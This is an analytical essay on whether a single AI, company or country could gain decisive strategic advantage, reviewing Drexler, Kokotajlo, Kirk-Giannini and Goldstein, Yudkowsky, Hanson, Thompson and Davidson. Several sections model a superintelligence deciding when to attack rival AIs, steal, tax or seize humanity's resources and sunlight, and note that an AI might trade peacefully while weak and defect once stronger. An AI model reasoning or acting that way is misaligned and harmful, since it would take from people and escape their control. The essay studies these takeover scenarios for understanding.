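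Drexler's most direct criticism of Bostrom concerns "superpowers", each of which only one agent can have at a time. He contrasts a superpower with a "supercapability", which is enormous by present standards but which many systems can have at once. A machine that could design a devastating weapon in an afternoon might have conquered the world of 2019, but it would have much less chance if equally capable systems had already spent years searching for such weapons and building defences against them.

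Drexler found it hard to imagine how most of the world's AI capacity could end up in one machine, given how many groups and tools contribute to research. But he allowed that fast progress with private tools could open wide gaps between groups and in effect concentrate strong capabilities in a leader. One company could own all the services, so his argument is stronger against a single mind than against a single owner, who could form a singleton by giving orders to thousands of separate systems. Such an owner would also have a division of labour in-house, which would help it produce more for itself. It would still need huge amounts of computing power, which Drexler expected to be critical for competing.

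Drexler returned to his predictions in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judges that his abstract model fits well, but admits that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, a single language model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code, and developers could adapt it to narrower jobs. This weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He still saw little reason to want general agents, but thought people would probably build them, and they have. Leading developers now sell general models that carry out long series of actions, since many customers would rather hand over a whole job than order its parts. But so far several competing firms rent these agents to the public, which is closer to Drexler's market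 in services than to one machine acting for itself.

### Keeping one's own ideas and using everyone else's

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30 percent chance that one project would be able to take over the world if it chose to.

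He begins by arguing that several times in the last 300 years, the most powerful state could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. By 1860, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete, and the Germany of 1939 would have overwhelmed the world of 1910. No state ever had a thirty-year lead, so the great powers kept each other in check. But if progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is only about four months to three years.

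Kokotajlo uses a simple model to answer the usual objection that, to get so far ahead, one project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. In the model, a project can publish each of its ideas or keep it secret, and can use its own ideas and any that others publish. Suppose there are ten projects. The leader has 12 ideas a year, the others have 10 each, and all of them publish half. The leader can use 57 ideas a year, its own 12 and 45 from the others, while each rival can use 56. If the leader stops publishing, it still has 57, but each rival drops to 50. The leader then gains seven ideas a year on every rival, although it produces only 12 of the world's 102.

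So the objection is wrong as it stands. The gap would grow even faster if ideas helped to produce more ideas, as long as the leader could keep its secrets and pay its bills. Kokotajlo thought leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research, because people and institutions would stay much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and was still four years behind. England had tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but Kokotajlo argued that a whole economy leaks far more than one company does. As for money, the AI laboratory DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept paying.

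In his illustration, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff, and the leader's advantage shrinks from a year to six months. He equates six months at that point with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, and only the upper part of that range reaches the thirty years his historical argument requires.

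Kokotajlo himself found a more serious error. He added a note to the post saying that the original argument "made a big mistake", and in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he recommended leaving the post out of a collection of posts from 2019. He had assumed that a three-year lead stays a three-year lead when everyone speeds up. Suppose the world produces 100 useful ideas a year, nearly all of them public, and the leader is three years, or 300 ideas, ahead. Then progress becomes ten times as fast, and secret work increases the leader's advantage to 330 ideas. A rival that gains 1,000 ideas a year can now close that gap in four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need an advantage of 3,000 ideas. That is about as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead at the old speed, which no industrial power managed.

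Kokotajlo allows that the number of ideas may matter more than the time it takes to catch up. Even then, the argument fails in the example, because 330 ideas are only about three years' progress at the old speed.

The share of all progress that the leader makes and keeps secret matters most. Suppose the stock of useful ideas doubles every year and rivals can use everything except the leader's secrets. If the secrets are 5 percent of the leader's stock, rivals are less than a month behind. If they are 30 percent, rivals are about six months behind. If the doubling time shrank to a month, the lead at 30 percent would be only about two weeks. Kokotajlo's revised view was that the more widely progress is spread, the more strongly this works against a decisive lead. A slow takeoff could still produce one if a single company did a large part of the important research, a much more demanding condition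 than the one he began with.

The other projects could also join forces against the leader. If the nine rivals in the earlier example shared everything with each other and nothing with the leader, they would have 90 ideas a year against its 12. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few gifted people who talk face to face. He added that a successful coalition is in effect one more project, though its victory would not be a case of one company outgrowing everyone else. Kokotajlo's leader is also far from self-sufficient, since it gets 45 of its 57 ideas from outside.

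### When one system could disable the others

In *The Polarity Problem* (2023), the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a formal model to examine how likely it is that one superintelligence will shape the future alone, given that at least one AI seeks power. The model compares four lengths of time. Lag time (LT) is how much later the second AI begins its takeoff than the first. Takeoff time (TT) is how long each AI then needs before it is free to pursue its own goals and able to attack or defend. Attack time (AT) and defence time (DT) are how long it then takes to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. An attack permanently disempowers any rival that has not completed its defence.

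Counting from the start of the first AI's takeoff, its attack can come no earlier than TT + AT. The second AI cannot complete its defence before LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time is the same on both sides, so it cancels out, and one system dominates if

AT < LT + DT

The three remaining quantities can be ordered in six ways. In four of them, attack time is shorter than at least one of the others, so the first AI is certain to win. The probabilities in the table are the paper's example for someone who expects a lag of months, an attack that takes days and a defence that takes about half as long as the attack.

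| Order, longest first | Outcome | Example probability |
|---|---|---|
| LT, AT, DT | One dominant system | 70% |
| LT, DT, AT | One dominant system | 20% |
| DT, AT, LT | One dominant system | 1% |
| DT, LT, AT | One dominant system | 1% |
| AT, LT, DT | Depends on the sum LT + DT | 4% |
| AT, DT, LT | Depends on the sum LT + DT | 4% |

For this person, the chance of one dominant system is at least 92 percent. The last two rows allow either outcome. If an attack takes ten days and the second AI is six days behind, it survives if it can defend itself in three days but not if it needs five.

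The answer depends almost entirely on the estimates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assign each quantity an average and a spread. With average times of 60 for the lag, 6 for the attack and 3 for the defence, one system almost certainly dominates. With averages of 15, 30 and 3, the first AI is typically 12 units too slow, and its chance of dominating falls to about 0.3 percent. Nobody has measured these quantities. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite computer security research that suggests attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, and that defenders may gain it when both invest a lot, because they can find and repair most of the flaws.

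In the model, contrary to Bostrom's view, the length of the takeoff makes no difference to the outcome. This follows from the assumptions that every AI's takeoff takes equally long and that a completed defence works however capable the attacker is. The model also heavily favours the leader. If attack and defence both take thirty days, a lead of one hour is enough for the first AI's attack to succeed, because the second AI cannot begin to defend itself until its own takeoff is over. If people had already installed good defences, such as software that finds and repairs its own flaws, the first attack might fail however long the lead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend giving defence this kind of head start, and Drexler's prepared world relies on the same idea.

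Later versions of the model let each AI decide whether to attack. Suppose an AI values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 50 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack if it thinks its chance of winning is more than 50 percent. If a failed attack is worth −100, because the rival would retaliate, the AI needs a chance of more than 75 percent. An AI that isn't sure it is the first has more reason to defend itself. So does one with many rivals, because it has to defeat all of them. With ten rivals and an independent 90 percent chance against each, its chance of defeating them all is about 35 percent. But if the rivals all run similar software, their defences may share a flaw, so the chances are not independent.

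An AI that disabled every other AI in this model would still not be a singleton, because it would have governments to deal with. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a conflict between AI and humanity would be more like a conventional war, which their model does not describe.

### Deep learning and the premises of 2008

While these writers were revising the theory, deep learning, in which developers train large networks of simple units on data, replaced most of the kinds of program that Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about in 2008. By the early 2020s, nearly all the leading language models were variants of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A training method that works in one laboratory therefore often works in another, and engineers who change jobs take useful knowledge with them. This favours Hanson, who had predicted that designs would converge, over Yudkowsky,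 who had expected rival AIs to be so different that they could hardly trade improvements. Yudkowsky was right in a narrower sense, because two models trained separately store what they learn in different patterns of numbers, and engineers generally can't move a skill from one to the other.

But they can copy learned abilities in other ways. A model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are a file that anyone with suitable chips can run, and some developers publish theirs. A developer without the weights can collect a model's answers and train another model on them, a method called distillation. Drexler's 2023 article cites an experiment in which much smaller models, trained this way for particular tasks, outperformed large ones. AIs can exchange much of what they know in ordinary text, though Yudkowsky had thought they would need a special language.

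This also supports Hanson's argument, but it depends on what the leader does. If a developer keeps its best model for internal use and protects the file, rivals can copy only the developer's published ideas. Easy copying also benefits the leader, which can run as many copies of a new model as the available chips allow as soon as training ends.

The high cost of training the best models supports Hanson's argument about production but fits badly with his picture of a large community of builders. Yudkowsky had imagined that a few deep insights might let a small project race ahead on whatever computers it could buy, rent or steal. Instead, training came to require enormous spending on chips, data centres and electricity, and DeepMind's losses in 2019 now look small. The leading developers depend on chipmakers, power companies and investors, and a project of that size is hard to hide. But high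 costs also mean that only a few organisations can compete. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and serve more customers, then spend the revenue on still more chips. It can build an advantage this way without any secret insight, while remaining just as dependent on its suppliers.

Progress in general ability surprised Yudkowsky as well as Hanson. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2021 that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued. Models acquired a wide range of skills largely by learning to predict text, as developers gave them more data and computing power. These results partly support each side of the old dispute over architecture and content. A simple general method did better than decades of hand-built knowledge, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. But the skills come from a vast body of human writing, which is content in Hanson's sense,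 and every large developer can obtain most of it.

The timing is stronger evidence against Yudkowsky's case for a single winner. He had argued that an intelligence explosion would normally begin before many AIs could understand and use one another's discoveries. But several developers were selling models that could write programs and help with research years before any system had outgrown the rest of the world. Yudkowsky takes the surprise as a sign that progress can be more extreme than his arguments required. A sudden jump could still come, but whoever made it would now face rivals, customers and governments that already had capable AI.

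## Would a dominant superintelligence trade with anyone?

A superintelligence so far ahead of its rivals, customers and governments that it could take whatever they own might still prefer to buy from them. People trade every day with others they could easily outproduce, and economists explain why with the theorem of comparative advantage. Since 2008, writers on AI have argued over whether the same reasoning would protect the weaker side from a superintelligence.

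### Ten for trading, a thousand for taking over

In a 2008 exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that doesn't care about people and has just gained a decisive lead, for example because it alone has nanotechnology. If it shares its technology and trades, it gets 10 "utilons", or units of whatever it values. If it takes over the universe, it gets 1,000. Yudkowsky thought it would obviously take over. Hanson replied that an "unfriendly" AI would of course fight if "unfriendly" meant that it saw itself in a total war, but that Yudkowsky had not yet defined the term.

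The two figures leave out the chance that an attack fails and the damage done by fighting. If the AI would lose only the trade it gave up, it should attack whenever its chance of success is above 1 percent. If failure means its own destruction, and it counts that as a loss of 1,000, it needs a chance above 50.5 percent. Now suppose a war uses up 200 of the AI's resources whether it wins or loses, and destroys goods and knowledge worth 300 that it would otherwise have captured. Victory is then worth 500 and defeat −200, so the AI should attack only if its chance of success is above 30 percent. The knowledge matters because engineers know a great deal about running a chip factory that nobody has written down, and an AI that killed them would lose it.

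*Paths to singleton* gives similar reasons why the strong don't take everything from the weak today. Conquest takes a lot of resources, the most important resource is often the people themselves, and enslaving them destroys much of their value. But an AI much stronger than each of its rivals could conquer them one after another with few losses, and because it can copy itself, it might use the captured resources without their former owners. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* adds that a country is not a single agent with plans for the next ten million years. Even if invading Britain would benefit the United States, the US government would struggle to persuade the American public to support it.

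In Yudkowsky's defence, he was describing an AI that already has the option of taking over, so he assumed that doing so would involve little risk or loss. For such a machine the comparison is reasonable, as long as it values extra resources that highly and no treaty binds it. We can't infer from it how a machine would behave before it had that option. A machine with a 20 percent chance of winning today might trade peacefully for years because it expected a 90 percent chance later. Its good record as a trading partner would then be poor evidence of what it would do once it was stronger.

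### How the better producer gains

According to the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, provided their relative costs differ. The economist David Ricardo illustrated this in 1817 with England and Portugal. England needs 100 hours of work to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine, while Portugal needs 90 and 80. If each country makes one unit of each good, England works 220 hours and Portugal 170. If England instead makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two of wine, and they swap one for one, England works 200 hours and Portugal 160. Portugal is better at making both, but each hour it spends on cloth is an hour it could have spent on wine, where its advantage is larger.

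*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* has a version with a machine, in which the cost is energy, measured in joules.

| | One hamburger | One cat video |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

With the energy it takes to make one video, the AI could make four hamburgers, while the person could make only one. So the person makes a video and sells it to the AI for two hamburgers. The person gets two hamburgers using 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video using 10 joules instead of 20. People who expect trade to continue with very capable machines are at least right that the AI can save energy by trading, even though it is 2,000 times better at making hamburgers and 500 times better at making videos.

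### Where the reasoning breaks down

Comparative advantage compares trading with being on one's own. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that each party must therefore own itself and be free to refuse. Suppose the AI can take the person's energy instead. Buying a video saves the AI 10 joules, but taking the 10,000 joules the person would have used lets it make 500 videos.

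According to *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, if the person could make 100 videos a day and history were to end after that day, the AI would try to seize the energy even with a 1 in 50,000 chance of success. That figure ignores the trade the AI would give up by trying. Buying 100 videos saves the AI 1,000 joules, and it could seize a million joules, so trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is more than 1 in 1,000. Trade therefore discourages theft, but only when theft is already very unlikely to succeed.

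*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* also describes a hypothetical dictator of England who conquers Portugal and forces its people to make whatever he chooses. He still has a reason to assign work efficiently, so comparative advantage can determine who makes the wine. But the dictator decides what the Portuguese receive for it. Before the conquest they could refuse a bad deal and live on their own output, whereas now they would die if they refused.

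Trade can also end without theft if dealing with the slower party uses more resources than it saves. A person might take days over work that the AI would finish in a second, and might make mistakes. If placing the order, waiting and checking the result used 15 joules, each purchased video would take 25 joules in total, and the AI would make its own for 20. Large orders would reduce this overhead, because using the same 15 joules to order a hundred videos would add only 0.15 joules to each. A superintelligence might therefore keep a few big standing contracts long after it had stopped hiring people for small jobs.

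The theorem also assumes a fixed set of trading partners, but an AI might build a better one. Suppose it can build a helper for 100,000 joules, the energy a person uses to make ten videos, and the helper makes videos for 5 joules each. The AI will then give no more than one hamburger for a video. The person could have cooked a hamburger with the energy needed to make the video, so neither side gains from trade. The helper saves the AI 5 joules on each video it would otherwise have bought, and so recovers the energy used to build it after 20,000 videos. More copies of the original AI would not have this effect, because each copy would still need 20 joules to make a video and would gain by buying one for 10. To stop gaining from trade with the person, the AI needs either a partner with different abilities or a better use for the person's energy.

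Ricardo's example avoids the last problem because its only input is labour, and nobody in Portugal can use an English worker's hour to make wine at the Portuguese rate. But whoever holds energy or land can use it at their own rate.

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) argues that a superintelligence would not leave Earth its sunlight merely because it could easily do so. Its example is an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so the AI would lose very little energy by leaving a gap for it. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French businessman, is about $77. But Arnault doesn't give people $77 merely because he can afford to, and he won't pay them $77 for a biscuit he could buy elsewhere for less. To trade for their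 sunlight, people would have to use it to make something the AI valued more than whatever it could make with the same light.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an indifferent superintelligence would spare Earth because space is so large, but it isn't evidence that a superintelligence would be indifferent. Yudkowsky estimates that all human bodies together need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, so an AI with even a slight wish to keep people alive would give up very little by doing so. He grants that the outcome depends entirely on whether it has that wish, and argues separately that developers don't know how to instil it.

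### Horses and the living wage

Even if nobody steals and the law protects everyone, gains from trade don't guarantee a wage that a person can live on. The usual comparison is with horses. Suppose a horse costs $10 a day to feed and stable, and a tractor can do the same hauling for $4. The horse may still have a comparative advantage at some task, but nobody will pay more than $4 for its day's hauling. Its owner loses at least $6 a day by keeping it for that work, so the owner sells it for slaughter and doesn't breed another. Europe now has about 90 percent fewer horses than it had in 1890. In Yudkowsky's words, the theorem of comparative advantage assumes that everyone's labour "just ontologically goes on existing", so it leaves out the cost of keeping the worker alive.

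*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* objects that horses never traded with their owners and could not opt out, so the theorem never applied to them. That is true, but the limit on pay also applies to workers who are free to refuse. If a machine does a job for $4, an employer has no reason to pay a person $10 for it. A person with a farm can refuse and live on what it grows, but someone with no land or savings still has to buy food.

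The hamburger example shows how much owning energy would matter. The AI can make 2,000 hamburgers from 10,000 joules. If several such AIs compete to buy energy, the price of that much energy could approach 2,000 hamburgers. A person who had to buy it to make a video could sell the video for at most four hamburgers, since the AI can make a video with the energy it uses for four hamburgers, so nobody would make videos for a living. But a person who already owned the energy could get rich by selling it instead of making videos. If only one AI were buying, it could offer far less than 2,000 hamburgers, because the owner could otherwise use the energy to cook only one.

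*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people are unlikely to share the fate of horses. People and AIs are far from perfect substitutes, so people can specialise. They also own the AIs and will spend some of the gains on things that other people make, whereas horses get no income from tractors. The article concedes that this is a plausible argument supported by history, not a mathematical deduction, and that guaranteed work may not pay enough to eat. The argument also assumes that people keep what they own.

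In 2008 Hanson expected future beings to enforce limited property rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves. Even people from an earlier age who produced nothing would then receive a tiny fraction of an enormous total income, which would be plenty to live on. He did not think anyone would enforce a system that gave nearly everything to a few. He also believed economists understood quite well how selfish creatures can cooperate if they spend somewhat more on policing. Yudkowsky's fear of a joint takeover applies to this argument too, because AIs that could inspect one another's code might easily agree to cut humans out of their legal systems.

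Hanson expects future beings to respect old property rights because otherwise they might fight one another over land and sunlight. Even if he is right about a world of many AIs, that reason doesn't apply to a singleton, which has no equals to fight. It would need some other reason to leave people anything.

### A model of trade and theft

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, looks for that reason in the machine's greed. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, imagines a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips and gives human welfare no weight. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy or steal it. Thompson makes people weaker in each successive version of the model.

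| Version | What people can still do | What the AI does if the condition holds | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Punish theft | Trades | Punishing costs people less than the theft does |
| Rival AIs | Move to another AI's territory | Takes a limited share | The AI is patient enough |
| One dominant AI | Produce less after a robbery | Taxes | The AI is patient enough |
| A single encounter | Refuse to produce a surplus | Pays in advance | The AI is patient enough |

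In the version with sanctions, the AI prefers theft to trade but prefers trade to punishment, so it will trade if it believes that people would punish theft. If people lose 8 from a theft and would lose 3 by punishing it, the threat is credible. If they would lose 12 by punishing it, they would do better to accept the loss, and the AI steals.

The middle two versions share a formula. If the AI steals everything, it gets a large amount *S* once. Afterwards it gets only a small amount *s* in each period, either because some people have moved their production to a rival's territory or because they no longer see any point in producing much. If it takes a moderate amount *T* each time, it can go on doing so indefinitely. The AI's patience is a number δ between 0 and 1, the value it gives today to one unit that it will receive in the next period. Restraint is at least as good as theft if

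*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*). With *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *s* = 2, the AI holds back if δ is at least 0.5.

Thompson calls a dominant AI a rational autocrat, following the economist Mancur Olson's work on rulers who gain from their subjects' prosperity. It might commit to a fixed tax rate, because people who trust the limit would invest more and so leave it more to tax. But it never trades, because Thompson assumes it gains more by taxing goods, for which it gives nothing in return, than by buying them.

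The AI buys from people only in the last version of the model, where it meets them once and has no stake in their future. If they have produced a large surplus, it takes everything. So they produce only enough to live on and offer to make more if the AI pays first. It accepts if it values receiving the goods later at least as much as leaving people alone now. For example, if the purchase is worth 6 to the AI and leaving people alone is worth 4, it must value a later payoff at least two-thirds as much as the same payoff now (δ ≥ 2/3). The idea comes from a study of how people traded with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. Thompson describes this as worse for people than taxation, but in the model's payoffs a successful sale on credit is as good for them as ordinary trade.

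Thompson concludes from these cases that the worst outcome can occur only if people cannot impose credible sanctions, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He thinks a short-sighted AI is unlikely because a digital mind can keep backups and has no natural lifespan.

This argument about patience is weaker than it looks. An AI that expects to live forever may still value a unit of resources more now than a year from now. If it can double its resources every year, one unit next year is worth half a unit today, so it acts as if δ were 0.5. That is the threshold in the example, and with any faster growth it would steal. An intelligence explosion might therefore make even an immortal AI act impatiently.

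The result also depends on *s* being smaller than *T*, so that the AI's income falls below the tax once it has robbed everyone. This is reasonable if the AI has no other source of zinc. But if it can take over the mines and run them with its own machines, its later income might be 7 a period instead of 2. Theft then brings 10 at once and 7 in every later period, while taxation brings only 6 per period, so theft is better however patient the AI is. In a footnote, Thompson defends the value of human output by appealing to comparative advantage. He suggests that the AI would leave the zinc to people because its thinking time would be worth more on interstellar engineering. This is the same argument as in the cat video example, and it assumes that the AI cannot easily build a better miner.

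The agreement to pay in advance also has a gap. In the model, the game ends once people have delivered the zinc, so the AI cannot take its payment back, although it is strong enough to take anything else. It also cannot force people to work. Thompson considers slavery in his conclusion and argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if this increased what the slaves produced over time. Horse owners made the same calculation, and they replaced their horses when tractors became cheaper.

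Other economists have suggested reasons for restraint that do not depend on human output. In a 2018 paper, Joshua Gans argues that a paperclip-making AI might hold back from seizing everything because it could lose control of the AIs it sent to gather resources. Thompson mentions the paper but assumes a machine that can control its agents. If Gans is right, taking over would be riskier for the machine than Yudkowsky's figure of 1,000 implies, even if it faced no serious human opposition.

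Thompson only briefly discusses a superintelligence that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, though it might do great harm through pollution or other side effects. People might pay it to stop, he argues, if they could define and enforce the terms. But a machine that doesn't need people's labour may still want their land and sunlight. People would also need something to pay it with, which is hard to find if it can already make everything it wants.

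An agent's ability to do without others therefore doesn't determine whether it would trade with them. The AI in the hamburger example could make every cat video itself, but it buys them because that is cheaper. Thompson's dominant AI relies on people for its zinc but never pays them.

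## 2025: could one country or company outgrow the rest of the world?

The AI in Thompson's model already dominates when it chooses between trading and taxing. Trade may also affect whether anyone becomes dominant, because rivals can copy the best products of a leader that sells them. Tom Davidson asked in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether the country that leads in AI could end up with more than 99 percent of world output just by growing faster. It might then gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Davidson calls his analysis speculative and deliberately leaves out what other countries' armies might do.

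Leopold Aschenbrenner had already made this prediction in a 2024 essay, *The Free World Must Prevail*. He thought it plausible that growth would reach tens of percent a year, and that the leaders' output would "trounce those behind" within a decade at most. Davidson tried to work out what this would require.

### A growth law that favours the largest economy

Davidson begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which for his purposes means AI and robots that can do both the mental and the physical work people do. A country with AGI can use its output to build more workers, who produce more output, which pays for still more workers. Added to the feedback loops that economies already have, this could make growth superexponential. He illustrates it with the equation d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*², where *Y* is output and *k* is a constant. Dividing by *Y*² and integrating from a starting output *Y*₀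 gives 1/*Y*₀ − 1/*Y* = *kt*, so

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Output becomes infinite at time 1/(*kY*₀), so a larger economy reaches that point sooner. Suppose *k* is 0.05 and two countries start with outputs of 1 and 0.8, with no trade or copying between them. The leader initially grows at 5 percent a year and the follower at 4 percent.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
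|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 56% |
| 10 | 2 | 1.3 | 60% |
| 15 | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 19 | 20 | 3.3 | 86% |
| 19.9 | 200 | 3.9 | 98% |

With equal exponential growth, the leader's share would stay at 56 percent.

In the superexponential case, the follower moves along the same curve as the leader, always five years behind. That gap matters little when output grows by 4 or 5 percent a year, but a great deal when it doubles every few months. In Davidson's example, the leader is 50 percent larger than its rival when growth is 3 percent, which puts it about 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings. The leader is then 128 times as large and has over 99 percent of their combined output, so growth doesn't have to come close to infinite for the argument to hold.

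The argument assumes that the lead stays the same length in years while everyone speeds up. Kokotajlo made that assumption in 2019 but later withdrew it, because a rival that can use mostly public ideas closes the gap much sooner when ideas arrive faster. The assumption holds in Davidson's equation only because each country's growth there depends solely on its own output.

The exact form of the equation matters less. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) proves that output can become infinite in finite time in an economy where a growing stock of data, *D*, leads to more automation. The proof compares this economy with a slower one that uses no labour, and shows that the explosion comes no later than 1/(*ωηD*^*η*) after the starting point. This date follows from d*D*/d*t* = *ωD*^(1+*η*), and with *η* = 1 it is Davidson's formula. The result requires people to keep reinvesting at least some fixed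 share of output. Any positive *η* makes growth superexponential, though a small one makes the larger economy's advantage build up more slowly.

### More than half of the world

However, countries trade with each other, so the relevant unit is the whole trading group. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while the rest of the world kept trading, the rest would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. It could then refuse any deal that would let the others keep up, whereas a country with a quarter could not credibly threaten to refuse, because its share would shrink towards zero if it did.

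Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 percent to 8 percent. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would go from a quarter of world output to a little over 70 percent. China would go from a fifth to two thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries and left it far below half, so it is poor evidence that any country could pass 50 percent. Davidson himself points out that trade has not given the United States a majority of world output in the past hundred years.

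A bloc could also pass the threshold. Davidson says the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. By his figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 percent. Without Australia, the share would fall to 49 percent. But the bloc would need less than half if the countries outside it did not all trade freely with one another.

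No country can currently make everything it needs to keep growing. If the United States suddenly had to produce advanced chips alone, for instance, it would have to rediscover much of what foreign suppliers know. Davidson accepts that a sudden break in trade would do great economic damage, and supposes it might cut every country's output to a third. But if the United States produced more than half of the world's output before the break, it would still do so afterwards, and could still outgrow the rest. It might therefore negotiate a deal that avoided the loss but preserved its lead, or reduce its trade gradually, so that its output grew more slowly but never fell.

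This answer depends on both sides losing about equally. Suppose the United States has 60 units of output and everyone else has 40. If both lose two thirds, the American share stays at 60 percent. If the others lose only one third, because they have more of the essential suppliers, they keep about 27 units and the United States keeps 20, or 43 percent of the total. The United States would then be on course to fall behind.

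The loss could be brief if growth was fast enough. If output falls to one third of its earlier level, recovering takes about 1.6 doublings, which is 19 months if output doubles every year and 11 days if it doubles every week. Davidson expects a country would accept a few weeks of slower growth in return for lasting dominance, but at the pace he expects just after AGI, the slower growth would last well over a year.

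### What the followers can copy

Davidson finds the objection about technological diffusion much more convincing. Countries behind the frontier can copy discoveries that the leader has to make for itself. In the twentieth century, Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States by adopting existing technology. In *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House likewise describes the last 25 years as a "great convergence" in which many developing countries grew faster than the richest ones, but it expects AI to bring a new wave of growth in the United States.

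AI developers have found it hard to prevent copying. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Davidson thinks a single graph in OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made such systems much easier to reproduce by showing that answers improved with more computing power. Customers can also distil a model they have bought access to, or take apart a robot they have bought.

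To see how much copying it would take to stop a leader, suppose the follower's growth depends on its own output, *F*, plus a fraction *s* of the leader's output, *L*. The leader grows at the rate *kL* and the follower at *k*(*F* + *sL*), so the leader pulls ahead only while *F* is less than (1 − *s*)*L*. A follower that starts with 80 percent of the leader's output keeps pace if *s* is 20 percent and catches up if *s* is higher. But if the leader already has 90 percent of their combined output, the follower needs an *s* of about 89 percent to keep pace. Copying is therefore most effective at preventing dominance early on, and a leader that kept its secrets for just the first few years might not need to keep them later.

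According to Davidson, keeping them would take a large government effort, because the interests of American firms differ from those of a country bent on dominance. A firm that sells robots abroad earns the full price, while the whole country bears the loss of its lead. The government would have to ban many such sales, and that would make the country poorer in the short run. It would also have to exclude friendly democracies, which many Americans would oppose.

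The location of factories makes this harder still. AI does mental work, which is worth most when combined with machines, materials and manual labor. Most of these are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI systems instructing workers in German factories in how to build better robots. If several AI companies competed, the German firms might keep most of the profit. Either way, the robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. American companies might still buy foreign factories or instruct their AIs not to help anyone copy a product, and Davidson leaves open how well either would work.

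He sees two ways the effort could happen. A small group might seize power in the United States, use obedient AIs to run the government and the economy, and ban any sales it chose. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc led by China could do the same to outgrow the United States and its allies. He is unsure whether diffusion would keep the leader below 90 percent of world output. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) also treats the outcome as open, and offers a framework for distinguishing a temporary first-mover gain from a self-reinforcing lead.

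### Splits within the winning side

If 51 people out of a hundred can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer that nobody began. Bostrom had raised a similar worry about groups that seize power together. Davidson replies that people sometimes take such risks anyway, as coup plotters do, and that the members might use AI to make a binding agreement never to split. He puts more weight on two other answers. A shared ideology such as democracy could justify excluding outsiders without justifying a later split. And if the winner is a single country, its government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

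The answer about government assumes that the government stays stronger than the firms and people who own the machines. If a few companies produced nearly everything, they, rather than the government, might decide who was excluded. A company or faction could then still outgrow the world, but its country as a whole would not share in the gains.

### Unclaimed resources and the step to control

Davidson's other main argument is about unclaimed resources, above all the sunlight that misses the Earth. Whoever captured it would have vastly more energy than everyone else combined. He is unsure whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 90 percent of this energy, since other countries would anticipate this and might claim shares too. Without some advantage to arriving first, everyone might take resources in proportion to their output, and nobody's share would change.

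Taking resources could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country reaches 90 percent of world output because its technology is far ahead. Eventually it approaches the limits of what technology can do, its growth slows and the others catch up. But if it claims 90 percent of the solar system's resources while it is ahead, the others will have the same technology but only the remaining tenth of the energy and materials.

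Arriving first in space may bring such an advantage. In a podcast episode from Forethought (2026), Davidson and Avi Parrack discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its large Starship rocket is in service. The American share of world output is far smaller. An early arrival could occupy scarce orbital slots and build equipment from material already in space. Rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites.

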